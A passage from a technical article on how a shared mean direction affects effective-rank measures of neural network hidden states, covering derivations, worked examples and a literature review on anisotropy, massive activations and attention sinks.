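The factor exp(h(s)) is at most 2, so most of the difference between R and R₀ comes from the exponent. At a mean share of 0.9, R is 1.38 times the tenth root of R₀.

For the participation ratio, the squared shares add up to s² + (1 − s)²Σqᵢ². With P₀ for the centred value,

P = 1/(s² + (1 − s)²/P₀).

The energy-threshold rank is 1 when s is at least the threshold τ. When s is below τ but the mean is still the largest direction, the other directions must account for the remaining τ − s, which is a fraction (τ − s)/(1 − s) of the centred energy. The uncentred rank is therefore one more than the centred rank at that lower threshold. For example, when s = 0.9, the uncentred k95 is one more than the centred k50. Kim and You prove that this shift by one is roughly right even without the perpendicular assumption. If the first singular direction is the direction of the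 mean, the first k + 1 uncentred directions hold the energy of the mean plus that of the first k centred directions, to within c₁².

These formulas also imply that an uncentred rank gives little information about the variation when the mean share is large. At s = 0.9, increasing the centred participation ratio from 10 to 1,000 increases the uncentred ratio only from 1.233 to 1.235, so the uncentred ratio depends almost entirely on s.

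The eigenvalue entropy rank retains slightly more information, but recovering R₀ from it means raising a number to the power 1/(1 − s), which is 10 when s = 0.9. Even if s is known exactly, an uncentred value rounded to 2.8 could come from a centred rank anywhere between about 960 and 1,370.

Uncentred ranks are safe to compare between two matrices only if their mean shares are similar. A matrix with R₀ = 400 and s = 0.9 has an uncentred rank of 2.52, while one with R₀ = 100 and s = 0.8 has 4.14, so leaving the mean in reverses their order. The order does not always change. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) measures the variety of language models' answers by the effective rank and participation ratio of their centred embeddings. Without centring, the values are smaller because the mean direction dominates the spectrum, but every prompt phrasing in the comparison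 still scores above the baseline.

### Limits for a mean in any direction

The mean of real hidden states is rarely perpendicular to all the variation, but some limits hold wherever it points. Let m be the unit vector along μ. The energy of X in that direction is ‖X₀m‖² + n‖μ‖², which is at least n‖μ‖². The first singular direction has the most energy of all, so σ₁² ≥ n‖μ‖² and

stable rank = ‖X‖²/σ₁² ≤ ‖X‖²/(n‖μ‖²) = 1/s.

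If the mean holds a share s of the uncentred matrix's energy, the first singular direction holds at least s, so the stable rank cannot exceed 1/s. For example, if the mean holds half the energy, the stable rank is at most 2, however many directions share the other half. The participation ratio is never more than the square of the stable rank, so it cannot exceed 1/s². The energy-threshold rank is 1 whenever s is at least the threshold τ.

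The eigenvalue entropy rank has a ceiling too, though it depends on the exact rank r. For a given largest share, the entropy is greatest when the other r − 1 directions split the remaining energy equally. Hence, for s of at least 1/r,

eigenvalue entropy rank ≤ exp(h(s)) · (r − 1)^(1−s).

In a model with 4,096 coordinates and a mean share of 0.9, the uncentred eigenvalue entropy rank is at most about 3.2, however the centred hidden states are distributed.

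*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) proves that the outputs of a layer's activation function have low stable rank in networks with random weights. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the mean accounts for 1/π of the energy (the sum of squared entries) when the inputs are standard normal, so the stable rank is at most π.

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) compares the stable rank with its ceiling of 1/s in untrained layers 256 coordinates wide. The stable rank was 3.09 for ReLU, against a ceiling of 3.14; 5.16 for GELU, against 5.35; and 7.86 for SiLU, against 8.33. For tanh, whose outputs are symmetric around zero and so have no mean to limit the rank, it was 50.66. The stable rank is thus close to 1/s when the mean is the largest direction and the data vary little along it, which random weights more or less guarantee.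 A trained network can have a second dominant direction, and its stable rank then depends on more than s.

### An example with 1,000 dimensions

Suppose hidden states have 1,000 coordinates, unit variance in every direction and a mean vector with squared length 9,000. Assume there are enough rows for the sample covariance to be the identity matrix. The average squared length of a row is then 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000, so s = 9,000/10,000 = 0.9.

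After centring, 1,000 directions hold equal energy. The participation ratio, the stable rank and both entropy ranks are all 1,000, while k90 is 900 and k95 is 950. Before centring, the second-moment matrix has an eigenvalue of 9,001 along the mean and 999 eigenvalues of 1.

- The stable rank is 10,000/9,001 = 1.11.
- The participation ratio is 10,000²/(9,001² + 999) = 1.23.
- The entropy of the energy shares is 0.095 from the mean direction and 0.920 from the other 999, which makes an eigenvalue entropy rank of exp(1.015) = 2.76.
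- The mean direction holds 90.01 per cent of the energy, so k90 is 1. Reaching 95 per cent takes another 499 directions, so k95 is 500.
- The singular-value entropy rank is about 737.

The data in this example vary in every direction, including along μ, so the mean isn't strictly perpendicular to the variation. But the variance along μ is only 1 part in 9,001 of the energy in that direction, and the closed-form rules agree with the exact results to within about one dimension. The k90 of 1 is sensitive to the size of the mean, because the mean share only just reaches 0.9. If the squared length of the mean were 8,000 instead of 9,000, the mean share would be 0.889 and k90 would be 100.

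The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths of the mean. Centring any of these matrices gives the values in the first row.

| Squared length of the mean | Mean share | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Eigenvalue entropy rank | k90 | k95 | Singular-value entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 63 | 800 | 900 | 927 |
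| 9,000 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.76 | 1 | 500 | 737 |
| 99,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1 | 1 | 331 |
| 999,000 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1 | 1 | 63 |

The singular-value entropy rank changes so much less than the others because it uses the singular values themselves, while the others use their squares. With a mean of squared length 9,000, the largest singular value is about 95 times each of the other 999. The mean therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the energy but only 8.7 per cent of the sum of the singular values.

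The earlier derivation works for this measure as well, with the mean's share a of the sum of singular values in place of s. For a perpendicular mean, the uncentred singular-value entropy rank is exp(h(a)) times the centred one to the power 1 − a. The two shares are related by

a/(1 − a) = √(s/((1 − s)N)), where N = (Σcᵢ)²/Σcᵢ².

This holds because the mean's singular value is √s · ‖X‖, while the others add up to √((1 − s)N) · ‖X‖. Davis and Drusvyatskiy call N the nuclear rank when they apply it to gradients. If the centred matrix has 1,000 equal nonzero singular values, N is 1,000. The mean then makes up half the sum of singular values only when s reaches about 0.999, at which point the rank has dropped to 2√1,000, or about 63. So the singular-value entropy rank is resistant to the mean but still affected by it, and it is more resistant when the centred spectrum is broad than when a few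 directions dominate it.

Everett found both outcomes in untrained networks 512 layers deep and 256 coordinates wide. In one design, the top direction at the last layer carried the mean and held 70 per cent of the energy, but the singular-value entropy rank was still about 128, half the width. A matrix of that width with that much energy in one direction can't have an eigenvalue entropy rank above 9.7. In the other design, the mean held nearly all the energy, and both entropy ranks collapsed.

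In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) computed RankMe on the trained language model Qwen3-0.6B, whose hidden states have 1,024 coordinates. At the last layer, centring raised RankMe from 770.63 to 822.50. At the middle layer, where the states have another dominant direction that remains after centring, RankMe rose only from 120.13 to 121.24.

Wang also rescaled every last-layer state to the same length, which brought the uncentred and centred values to 765.11 and 818.28, a difference of 6.5 per cent. For rows of equal length, the mean share is the average cosine similarity between rows, which Wang measured as 0.394 in copies of the model after 1,000 steps of ordinary further training. N is unknown but must lie between the centred eigenvalue entropy rank of 192 and the centred RankMe, so the formula gives a difference of between 6 and 14 per cent. The measured 6.5 per cent is at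 the low end of that range, although the mean share comes from slightly different weights and nobody has checked that the mean is perpendicular to the variation.

### When centring lowers the rank

Centring can also reduce an effective rank. The two points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have mean (1, 0) and vary only vertically. Before centring, both singular values are √2, so every measure gives 2. After centring, the points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on a single line through the origin, so every measure gives 1. Centring removed the horizontal direction, which contained only the mean and had as much energy as the variation.

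The closed-form rules show when this happens for a perpendicular mean.

- For the participation ratio, P is greater than P₀ when s²P₀ + (1 − s)² is less than 1, which simplifies to s < 2/(P₀ + 1).
- For the stable rank, with S₀ for the centred value, the condition is s < 1/S₀.
- For the eigenvalue entropy rank it is h(s) > s ln R₀. When R₀ is large, this means that s is below about 2.7/R₀.

With one axis of variation, P₀, S₀ and R₀ are all 1, and centring lowers the rank for any perpendicular mean. With 1,000 equal directions, it does so only if the mean's share of the energy is below 0.2, 0.1 and 0.27 per cent respectively. When there are many directions of variation, centring therefore lowers the rank only if the mean has at most about as much energy as one of them.

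The reduction can never be more than 1 for these three measures, whichever way the mean points. For the eigenvalue entropy rank this follows from Roy and Vetterli's inequality for positive semidefinite matrices. M is the sum of C and μμᵀ, and μμᵀ has an effective rank of 1, so R is at most R₀ + 1. For the stable rank, split the energy in the numerator:

‖X‖²/σ₁² = ‖X₀‖²/σ₁² + n‖μ‖²/σ₁² ≤ S₀ + 1,

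since σ₁ is at least c₁ and σ₁² is at least n‖μ‖². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same limit for the participation ratio. The effect of centring is thus very lopsided: it can take away one dimension at most, but it can add hundreds.

A mean that isn't perpendicular to the cloud can raise the uncentred rank in a different way, by adding to a direction in which the cloud varies little. The four-point cloud from the first section has a centred participation ratio of 1.47. If its centre is 1.22 units from the origin along the horizontal axis, the squared mean adds enough to the smaller variance to match the larger one, and the uncentred participation ratio is 2.

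When the mean share is small, centring barely raises or lowers the measured rank. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measures the effective rank of a gradient matrix, with one row per training image, for an image classifier trained with half its labels corrupted. The effective rank peaked at 85.99 with centring and 85.34 without it, a difference far smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was almost 4. If this is the eigenvalue version of effective rank, a perpendicular mean would have to hold more than about 4 per cent of the energy to shift a rank of 86 by much more than 1.

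### When the first direction is the mean

Whether centring will change a rank depends on how much of the first singular direction's energy comes from the mean. Putting the singular value decomposition into the definition μ = Xᵀ**1**/n gives

μ = (1/√n)(σ₁β₁v₁ + σ₂β₂v₂ + …),

where βₖ is the dot product of uₖ with the all-ones vector scaled to unit length. In terms of the data, βₖ is the average position of the rows along vₖ divided by their root-mean-square position. It is close to 1 or −1 if nearly all the rows lie on the same side of the origin at similar distances, and close to 0 if positive and negative positions cancel. A direction contributes strongly to the mean only if it has both a large singular value and a βₖ far from zero.

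In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this expansion to explain why the mean and the top direction coincide in a Qwen3-0.6B model they trained. Late in training, at one of its deepest layers, almost all tokens had a positive cosine similarity with the mean direction, while the signs along v₂ were mixed. The cosine similarity between μ and v₁ was about 0.99.

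Taking squared lengths on both sides of the expansion gives a further identity,

s = p₁β₁² + p₂β₂² + …

The βₖ² add up to at most 1, so s can't exceed p₁, which proves the 1/s bound a second time. An analyst can also use s, p₁ and p₂ to check quickly whether centring will remove the top direction. It will if s is close to p₁ and p₁ is well above p₂, because the top direction is then essentially the mean. If p₁ is large but s is small, the top direction will survive. Its energy after centring is σ₁²(1 − β₁²), so c₁² is at least that large. Honeine proves an equivalent inequality and credits Cadima and Jolliffe with an earlier version.

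The exact condition for the mean to be the first uncentred direction appears in Nunes (2026), in *Large Signal Libraries*, a paper about averaging thousands of trading signals. Split each row into its position along μ and a sideways remainder. The mean is the unique first direction if and only if

1. the position along μ is uncorrelated with the remainder, and
2. the average squared position along μ is greater than the average squared position along any sideways direction.

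Being uncorrelated is a weaker requirement than being perpendicular, because it allows the data to vary along the mean. Nunes also works out the case of unit-length rows spread symmetrically around the mean in q dimensions, where the second condition requires only that the average squared position along the mean exceed 1/q. For rows with 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.024 per cent of the energy, so even a slight common offset can determine the first direction if the rows vary equally in all other directions.

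If the first uncentred eigenvector is parallel to the mean, centring subtracts ‖μ‖² from its eigenvalue and leaves the other eigenvectors and their eigenvalues unchanged. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) infers that the first centred eigenvector is then the second uncentred one, the second is the third, and so on, with the same eigenvalues. This holds only if the centred data vary least along the mean. Otherwise the mean's direction appears before the end of the centred list, with an eigenvalue equal to the variance along it. For example, if a cloud centred at (10, 0) has a variance of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, its first eigenvector is horizontal both before and after centring, and removing that direction would remove most of the variation.

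If position along the mean does correlate with the remainder, the first direction tilts away from μ by some angle θ. Kim and You's bound on this angle is loose, and a tighter one takes only a little more work. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to v₁ in the plane that contains v₁ and μ. Since v₁ is an eigenvector of M, the product wᵀMv₁ is zero, so wᵀCv₁ must cancel (w·μ)(μ·v₁), whose size is ½‖μ‖² sin 2θ. For perpendicular unit vectors, wᵀCv₁ is never larger than half the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of C. Therefore

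sin 2θ ≤ (λmax − λmin)/‖μ‖²,

with θ below 45° whenever the right-hand side is less than 1. This is a special case of the Davis–Kahan theorem on how far a perturbation can rotate an eigenvector. For the cloud at (10, 10) it gives 0.215°, which is the actual angle.

The difference λmax − λmin is at most the total variance, so sin 2θ is also at most (1 − s)/s. Whatever the shape of the cloud, the first singular direction is therefore within 3.2° of the mean when the mean share s is 0.9, and within 0.3° when s is 0.99.

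## Where the shared mean direction comes from

In many networks, the vectors for unrelated words point in similar directions. Researchers call this anisotropy, and early work treated it as a flaw in word representations. A shared direction can arise from random weights before training, and training can then strengthen it. In one small language model, the shared direction roughly encodes how common each word is.

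### Anisotropy in word vectors and hidden states

The early evidence came from word embeddings, which give each word one vector whatever its context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) compared five sets of English embeddings. The mean vector was between a quarter and just over half as long as the average word vector, so the mean share was at most 6.5 per cent at the low end of that range and at most 29 per cent at the high end. After the mean was subtracted, the two directions with the most remaining variance varied with word frequency. Removing the mean and two or three such directions improved scores on sentence-similarity tests by an average of 4 per cent across 21 datasets.

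In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) named the problem and looked for its cause in training. Many language models use the same vectors to represent input words and to predict output words. Gao and colleagues observed that most of the learned embeddings in such models end up in a narrow cone.

The way these models learn may explain this. Each training step moves the embedding of the correct next token towards the current hidden state and all other embeddings away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so its embedding mostly moves away from the hidden states. If the hidden states have a common direction, rare tokens' embeddings all drift the opposite way. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports this explanation with an experiment in which freezing rare tokens' embeddings during training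 reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the context-dependent hidden states of randomly chosen words in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. For rows of equal length this average is the mean share, so an average of 0.6 limits the uncentred stable rank of length-normalised states to about 1.7.

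Ethayarajh also measured how well a single vector could represent all of a word's hidden states, using the share of energy in the first singular direction of the matrix of those states. This share is one divided by the matrix's stable rank. It is high for any set of words whose hidden states share a large mean, so Ethayarajh subtracted the score of randomly chosen words. The adjusted score was less than 5 per cent on average.

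This correction differs from centring. Suppose the mean of all words holds 90 per cent of the energy of one word's states, the word's own offset from that mean holds 5 per cent, and variation between contexts holds the other 5 per cent. The word scores 95 per cent and random words score about 90, so the corrected score is about 5 per cent. Centring instead removes the overall mean from the states, and the word's own offset then holds half the remaining energy. Ethayarajh's result is therefore compatible with a much larger role for the word itself than 5 per cent suggests.

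Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the similarity to a few coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 pairs of tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97 per cent of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

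They concluded that anisotropy isn't a property of the whole space. This makes no difference to effective rank, because a mean of a given length limits the uncentred stable rank equally whether it lies along one coordinate or is spread across all 768.

Some of these coordinates also vary widely between tokens, so centring alone doesn't remove their influence. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer, similarities computed from the other coordinates explained less than 3 per cent of the variance in the original similarities. They then standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, after which cosine similarities agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the coordinates dominating the similarities did not dominate the models' predictions.

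### Random weights and uncentred activation functions

Ethayarajh suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to the way models combine words with their context, or at least a by-product of it. Transformers bring in context through attention, but Everett found a shared direction in much simpler networks with random weights and no attention. In both kinds of network, each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so the mean of the stream is the sum of the means of those outputs.

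Within each block, a random matrix multiplies the input and an activation function f then acts on each coordinate. With a normalised input, the numbers that f receives behave like draws z from a standard normal distribution. The block's output then has an average of E[f] in every coordinate and an average square of E[f²], so the mean holds a fraction

c = E[f]²/E[f²]

of the output's energy. For ReLU, E[f] is 1/√(2π) and E[f²] is ½, which gives the share of 1/π mentioned earlier, or about 0.32. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, c is about 0.19, and for tanh it is 0.

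In a deep network, the size of the total mean depends on whether the blocks' means point the same way. If ℓ blocks add means of equal length m and any two of them have cosine similarity ρ, then

‖μ‖² = m²[ℓ + ℓ(ℓ − 1)ρ].

The length of the total grows like √ℓ when ρ is 0, as in a random walk, and eventually in proportion to ℓ when ρ is positive. After 512 blocks, it is about 23 times the length of one block's mean if ρ = 0, and about 290 times if ρ = 1/π.

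Everett shows that ρ equals c in blocks with a single matrix. The derivation assumes that the shared mean already dominates the stream.

1. After normalisation, every input to the block is nearly the same vector.
2. Coordinate i of the output is therefore about f(gᵢ) for every input, where gᵢ is a standard normal number that depends only on that block's weights.
3. The squared length of the block's mean is about d·E[f²].
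4. Two blocks have independent weights, so the dot product of their means is about d·E[f]².
5. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives c.

The blocks' mean outputs are similar because they share a component along the all-ones direction. ReLU never produces a negative output, so every block's mean has a positive component along (1, 1, …, 1) whatever its weights are. The means should be even more alike early in the network, where the shared mean does not yet dominate and the inputs vary more. Averaging over varied inputs evens out the differences between coordinates and brings each mean closer to the all-ones direction.

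Standard transformer blocks have a second matrix after the activation function. It maps the all-ones component to a different random direction in each block, so the blocks' means become unrelated. The two designs whose entropy ranks diverged in Everett's networks, which were 256 coordinates wide and 512 blocks deep, differ in whether they have this second matrix.

| Block | Average cosine between blocks' means | Growth of the mean's length | Energy in the top direction at the last block |
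|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix, ReLU | 0.320 | ℓ^0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two matrices, ReLU | 0.002 | ℓ^0.56 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.000 | none beyond sampling noise | 0.08 |

The 0.70 for two matrices may look surprising, since a single block's mean holds only 0.32 of its output's energy. Feedback accounts for the difference. Once the stream has a shared mean, the inputs to the next block resemble one another, and so do its outputs. With ReLU and wide random layers, inputs with cosine similarity s produce outputs with cosine similarity

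κ(s) = [√(1 − s²) + s(π − arccos s)]/π.

This is 1/π at s = 0 and stays above s until both reach 1. Each block adds about half as much energy as the original input had, and a fraction κ(s) of it belongs to the mean. The stream's mean share therefore follows approximately

ds/dτ = κ(s) − s, with τ = ln(1 + ℓ/2).

Starting from s = 0, the equation gives a mean share of 0.71 after 512 blocks and a growth exponent of about 0.54 between blocks 50 and 512. Both are close to Everett's measurements. A second matrix slows the growth of the mean share but does not stop it, and the share would take about 6,000 blocks to reach 0.8.

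LayerNorm's subtraction removes only the all-ones direction, and Everett's tests of normalisation in one-matrix networks reflect this. Subtracting the average coordinate from each block's output kept the singular-value entropy rank at 74.5 per cent of the width after 512 blocks, while RMSNorm in the same position left it at 0.8 per cent. Applying LayerNorm to the block's input instead only slowed the collapse, because the activation function creates a new mean afterwards. With two matrices, the mean can point in any direction, so LayerNorm's subtraction would usually remove little of it.

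A dominant mean at initialisation doesn't necessarily harm training. Everett trained one-matrix and two-matrix networks to classify small images, with RMSNorm on the block inputs. Their best accuracies were within a percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000 blocks, although the one-matrix networks started with an effective rank of about 2. The task is easy, so a dominant mean might still harm training on a harder one.

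Word frequency can also produce a dominant direction before training, one that differs from the mean. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that the embeddings entering an untrained transformer have a stable rank below a limit that depends only on how often each token occurs, because every occurrence of a token has the same embedding. If one token makes up 5 per cent of the text and all embeddings have the same length, its direction holds at least 5 per cent of the energy, so the stable rank is at most 20. But if the embeddings are perpendicular to one another, this token adds only 0.25 per cent to the mean share, so centring would leave most of the energy in its direction.

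### How training strengthens the mean

Everett's results depend on the blocks having independent weights, which training changes. Cao and colleagues followed the mean while they trained a Qwen3-0.6B model on 100 billion tokens. They measured it by the ratio

R = ‖μ‖/√(‖X‖²/n),

the length of the mean divided by the root-mean-square length of a row. Squaring R gives the mean share s exactly, so an R of 0.9 means that the mean holds 81 per cent of the energy.

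R generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The mean was already closely aligned with the top singular direction in the first layer at step 10,000, and by step 170,000 their cosine similarity was near 0.99 in one of the deepest layers. R is more useful than this cosine similarity for interpreting effective rank, because even a small mean can determine the top singular direction.

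Cao and colleagues measured R before and after each operation inside a block to find out which parts of the model enlarge the mean. Early in training, both attention and the feed-forward layers increased R, and the feed-forward layers also changed the mean's direction substantially. Late in training, most of the increase came from the feed-forward layers, while attention mainly changed the direction. Everett's explanation involves only feed-forward layers, so it cannot account for the early contribution from attention.

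The mean also came to dominate the largest entries of the activation matrix. Cao and colleagues took the largest 0.1 per cent of entries by absolute value and divided the square of each entry's column mean by the square of the entry. In deep layers, the median ratio rose from almost zero early in training to about 95 per cent late in training. A ratio of 95 per cent means that the column mean is about 97 per cent as large as the entry.

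They explain this by assuming that each column is normally distributed around its mean, which fitted the data much better after they subtracted the mean than before. In a column with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3, about 2.3 per cent of entries exceed 5 in absolute value. With a mean of 0, only about 6 in 10 million would, so a moderate shift in the mean can make extreme entries about 40,000 times as common.

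Such entries make training with four-bit numbers harder, because four-bit formats store numbers in small blocks that share a scale, and one very large entry causes the others in its block to be rounded more coarsely. Cao and colleagues' method, Averis, subtracts the mean row, rounds the mean and the remainder to four bits separately, and adds their contributions after the matrix multiplication.

On Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary four-bit training ended with a loss 2.70 per cent above that of 16-bit training. Averis reduced the gap to 1.19 per cent. A common alternative, which mixes neighbouring coordinates with a Hadamard transform, reduced it only to 2.05 per cent. Combining the two methods reduced it to 0.94 per cent. Averis added about 2 per cent to the time for each training step.

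On a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the gaps were 1.03 per cent for ordinary four-bit training, 1.10 per cent with the Hadamard transform and 0.81 per cent with Averis. Each result comes from a single run with simulated four-bit arithmetic, so the small differences on the larger model are weak evidence. The larger gains on the smaller model suggest that the mean causes much of the rounding error there.

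Gradients have a much weaker shared direction than activations. In Everett's untrained networks, the gradients developed no shared direction, because each block multiplies them by its own independent weights. Cao and colleagues found only a weak shared direction in the gradients of their trained model. Subtracting it reduced the rounding error from 13.6 to 13.5 per cent.

### A mean that reflects word frequency

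The mean can carry information that the model uses. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Zanmin Wang, 2026) describes a language model that keeps its working state in one vector of 2,496 coordinates, which it updates after every token. The model has 130 million parameters and predicts text somewhat worse than a 12-layer transformer of the same size.

The mean of the state hardly depends on the text. The means of eight different batches had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.988. Within a sequence, the running average of the state reached a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the overall mean by the tenth token.

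Zanmin Wang investigated what the mean represents by passing it through the model's output layer, which turns a state into a score for every token that could come next. The ten highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation and common function words such as "and", "the" and "to". Across the vocabulary, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the tokens' frequencies in the training text. The average of the input embeddings gave a completely different top ten, so the mean is not simply the average input.

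This makes sense if the mean acts as a default prediction. When the context gives little information, the best guess follows overall word frequencies, and a constant part of the state can supply that guess at every step. But a correlation of 0.46 is moderate, so the mean must also contain something else or represent frequencies only roughly.

Zanmin Wang tested whether the mean exists only to supply this default by giving a smaller model an adjustable bias in its output layer, which could store word frequencies directly. The bias learned to favour the same function words, but the mean became only about 6 per cent shorter. Wang infers that the mean has another purpose, perhaps as a fixed reference for RMSNorm. RMSNorm rescales every vector to the same length, so it would erase the difference between a weak and a strong signal in the same direction. Adding a large constant vector preserves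 that difference, because the strength of the signal then changes the direction of the sum.

The test doesn't establish this, because nothing in training penalises a model for storing frequencies in both the mean and the bias. The mean could therefore persist even if the bias made it unnecessary. Zanmin Wang also didn't remove the mean to see how much worse the predictions would get.

Zanmin Wang gives the mean's length as 58 per cent of a typical state's length, but the paper's own figures for these lengths, about 107 and 132, give 81 per cent. Squaring this ratio, with a small allowance for the spread in lengths, gives a mean share of about 0.65. The paper's average cosine similarity between states as far as 1,500 tokens apart is also about 0.65, which supports this value. After each sequence's mean is subtracted, the similarity falls to about zero within 256 tokens, so the high uncentred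 value isn't a sign of long memory.

With s = 0.65, the uncentred stable rank cannot exceed 1/s, or about 1.5, so the paper's reported stable rank of 40 must describe centred data. The 58 per cent figure leads to the same conclusion, since the limit would be 1.7 if that figure were the share of energy and about 3 if it were the ratio of lengths. The reported participation ratio of 398 must also describe centred data, because its uncentred limit is 1/s², or about 2.4.

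The other measurements are consistent with this reading. The centred energy is about 6,060 per state, so a stable rank of 40 puts about 150 of it in the top direction. The top direction must have at least as much variance as the most variable coordinate, and 150 is above that coordinate's 128. However, the paper also calls the mean the top principal component in the experiment with the bias, a description that normally applies only when the analyst has not subtracted the mean.

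### Changes in the study of anisotropy since 2021

Later work found shared directions outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a model that processes text by updating a state instead of using attention. Its final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 1.4 per cent of their length. The paper attributes this to the model writing every token into its state through the same matrices. The model's averaged token outputs varied clearly between the sentences, so the mean share can depend heavily on which vectors an analyst takes from a model.

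The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large language models and found that the embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states as a routine check. A high average means that other similarity-based measures may also be too high.

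Researchers have also become less certain that anisotropy is a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that the structure of syntax may favour representations with few dimensions, and that training amplifies those dimensions. On this view, some anisotropy may help a model to generalise. This argument concerns the directions in which hidden states vary, so it doesn't explain why they share a large constant offset.

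*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes high cosine similarity, which occurs when vectors cluster in a narrow region, from variance concentrated along a few axes. Column centring removes the mean that causes the high similarity, but it doesn't remove the concentration of variance, so the effective rank stays low.

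## When a few huge tokens keep the rank near one

Column centring removes a direction that all tokens share, but it barely affects a direction that comes from a few extremely long hidden states. Most transformer language models produce such states. Through the middle layers, the first token's hidden state is often hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others, and the eigenvalue entropy rank is then close to 1 with or without centring.

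### Massive activations and attention sinks

These hidden states are long because they contain massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. The middle blocks usually add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller in those coordinates, so the extreme values persist until one or more blocks near the end cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state is similar in size to the others until one layer, where it suddenly grows.

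Sun and colleagues trace the growth to feed-forward layers that multiply two linear functions of their input. For a few coordinates k, the output is approximately

λₖ(w·h)²,

where h is the normalised hidden state, λₖ is a very large constant and w is a direction that is nearly the same for all these coordinates. A token that lines up with w therefore gets huge values in all of them at once, in nearly fixed proportions.

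The first token lines up with w because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and in every model more than 98 per cent of the items developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

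The same tokens usually become attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention weight whatever their meaning. An attention head updates each token with a weighted average of vectors, called value vectors, from that token and earlier ones. The weights must add up to 1 even if nothing earlier is relevant. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that a sink's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than those of other tokens. A head that puts its weight on a sink therefore changes the residual stream very little.

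Attention sinks don't need massive activations, however. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, one of which had a second normalisation step after each block. With that step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. Long hidden states can keep the effective rank near one regardless of how much attention they receive.

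The long hidden states carry almost no information about the text. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* that after normalisation the coordinates of the sink token in LLaMA-2-7B had a variance of about 10⁻⁴ across inputs, against about 1 for ordinary tokens. When they replaced the sink tokens' contributions with precomputed constants, LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on eight reasoning tests stayed at 62.44 per cent, and its perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.48. The same replacement lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by about one percentage point. A model can have several such constant vectors, each for a different kind of sink token.

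Chen and colleagues distinguish these spikes from coordinates that are large for every token. A coordinate that is large and has the same sign in every row contributes to the shared mean, so centring reduces it, but centring has little effect on a spike in only one row per sequence.

### How little centring removes

Suppose a dataset has B sequences of T tokens each, so that n = BT. One token in each sequence has the same huge hidden state h, and the others are so short that we can treat them as zero. The mean row is then μ = h/T, and

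- the total energy is B‖h‖²;
- the energy of the mean is n‖μ‖² = BT·‖h‖²/T² = B‖h‖²/T;
- the mean share is s = 1/T.

With T = 256 tokens per sequence, centring removes 0.4 per cent of the energy. It turns each huge row into (1 − 1/T)h and every other row into −h/T. All the rows still lie on one line through the origin, so every measure of effective rank is 1 before and after. If each sequence has k huge tokens with the same hidden state, centring removes k/T of the energy, which is only 1.2 per cent for three tokens in 256.

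The left singular vector u₁, which gives the rows' positions along the top direction, distinguishes this case from a shared mean. If a shared mean dominates, all n entries of u₁ have the same sign and are close to 1/√n in absolute value, so β₁ from the section on centring is close to 1. If one token per sequence dominates, B entries are about 1/√B and the rest are close to zero, so β₁ is about 1/√T, or 0.06 for sequences of 256 tokens.

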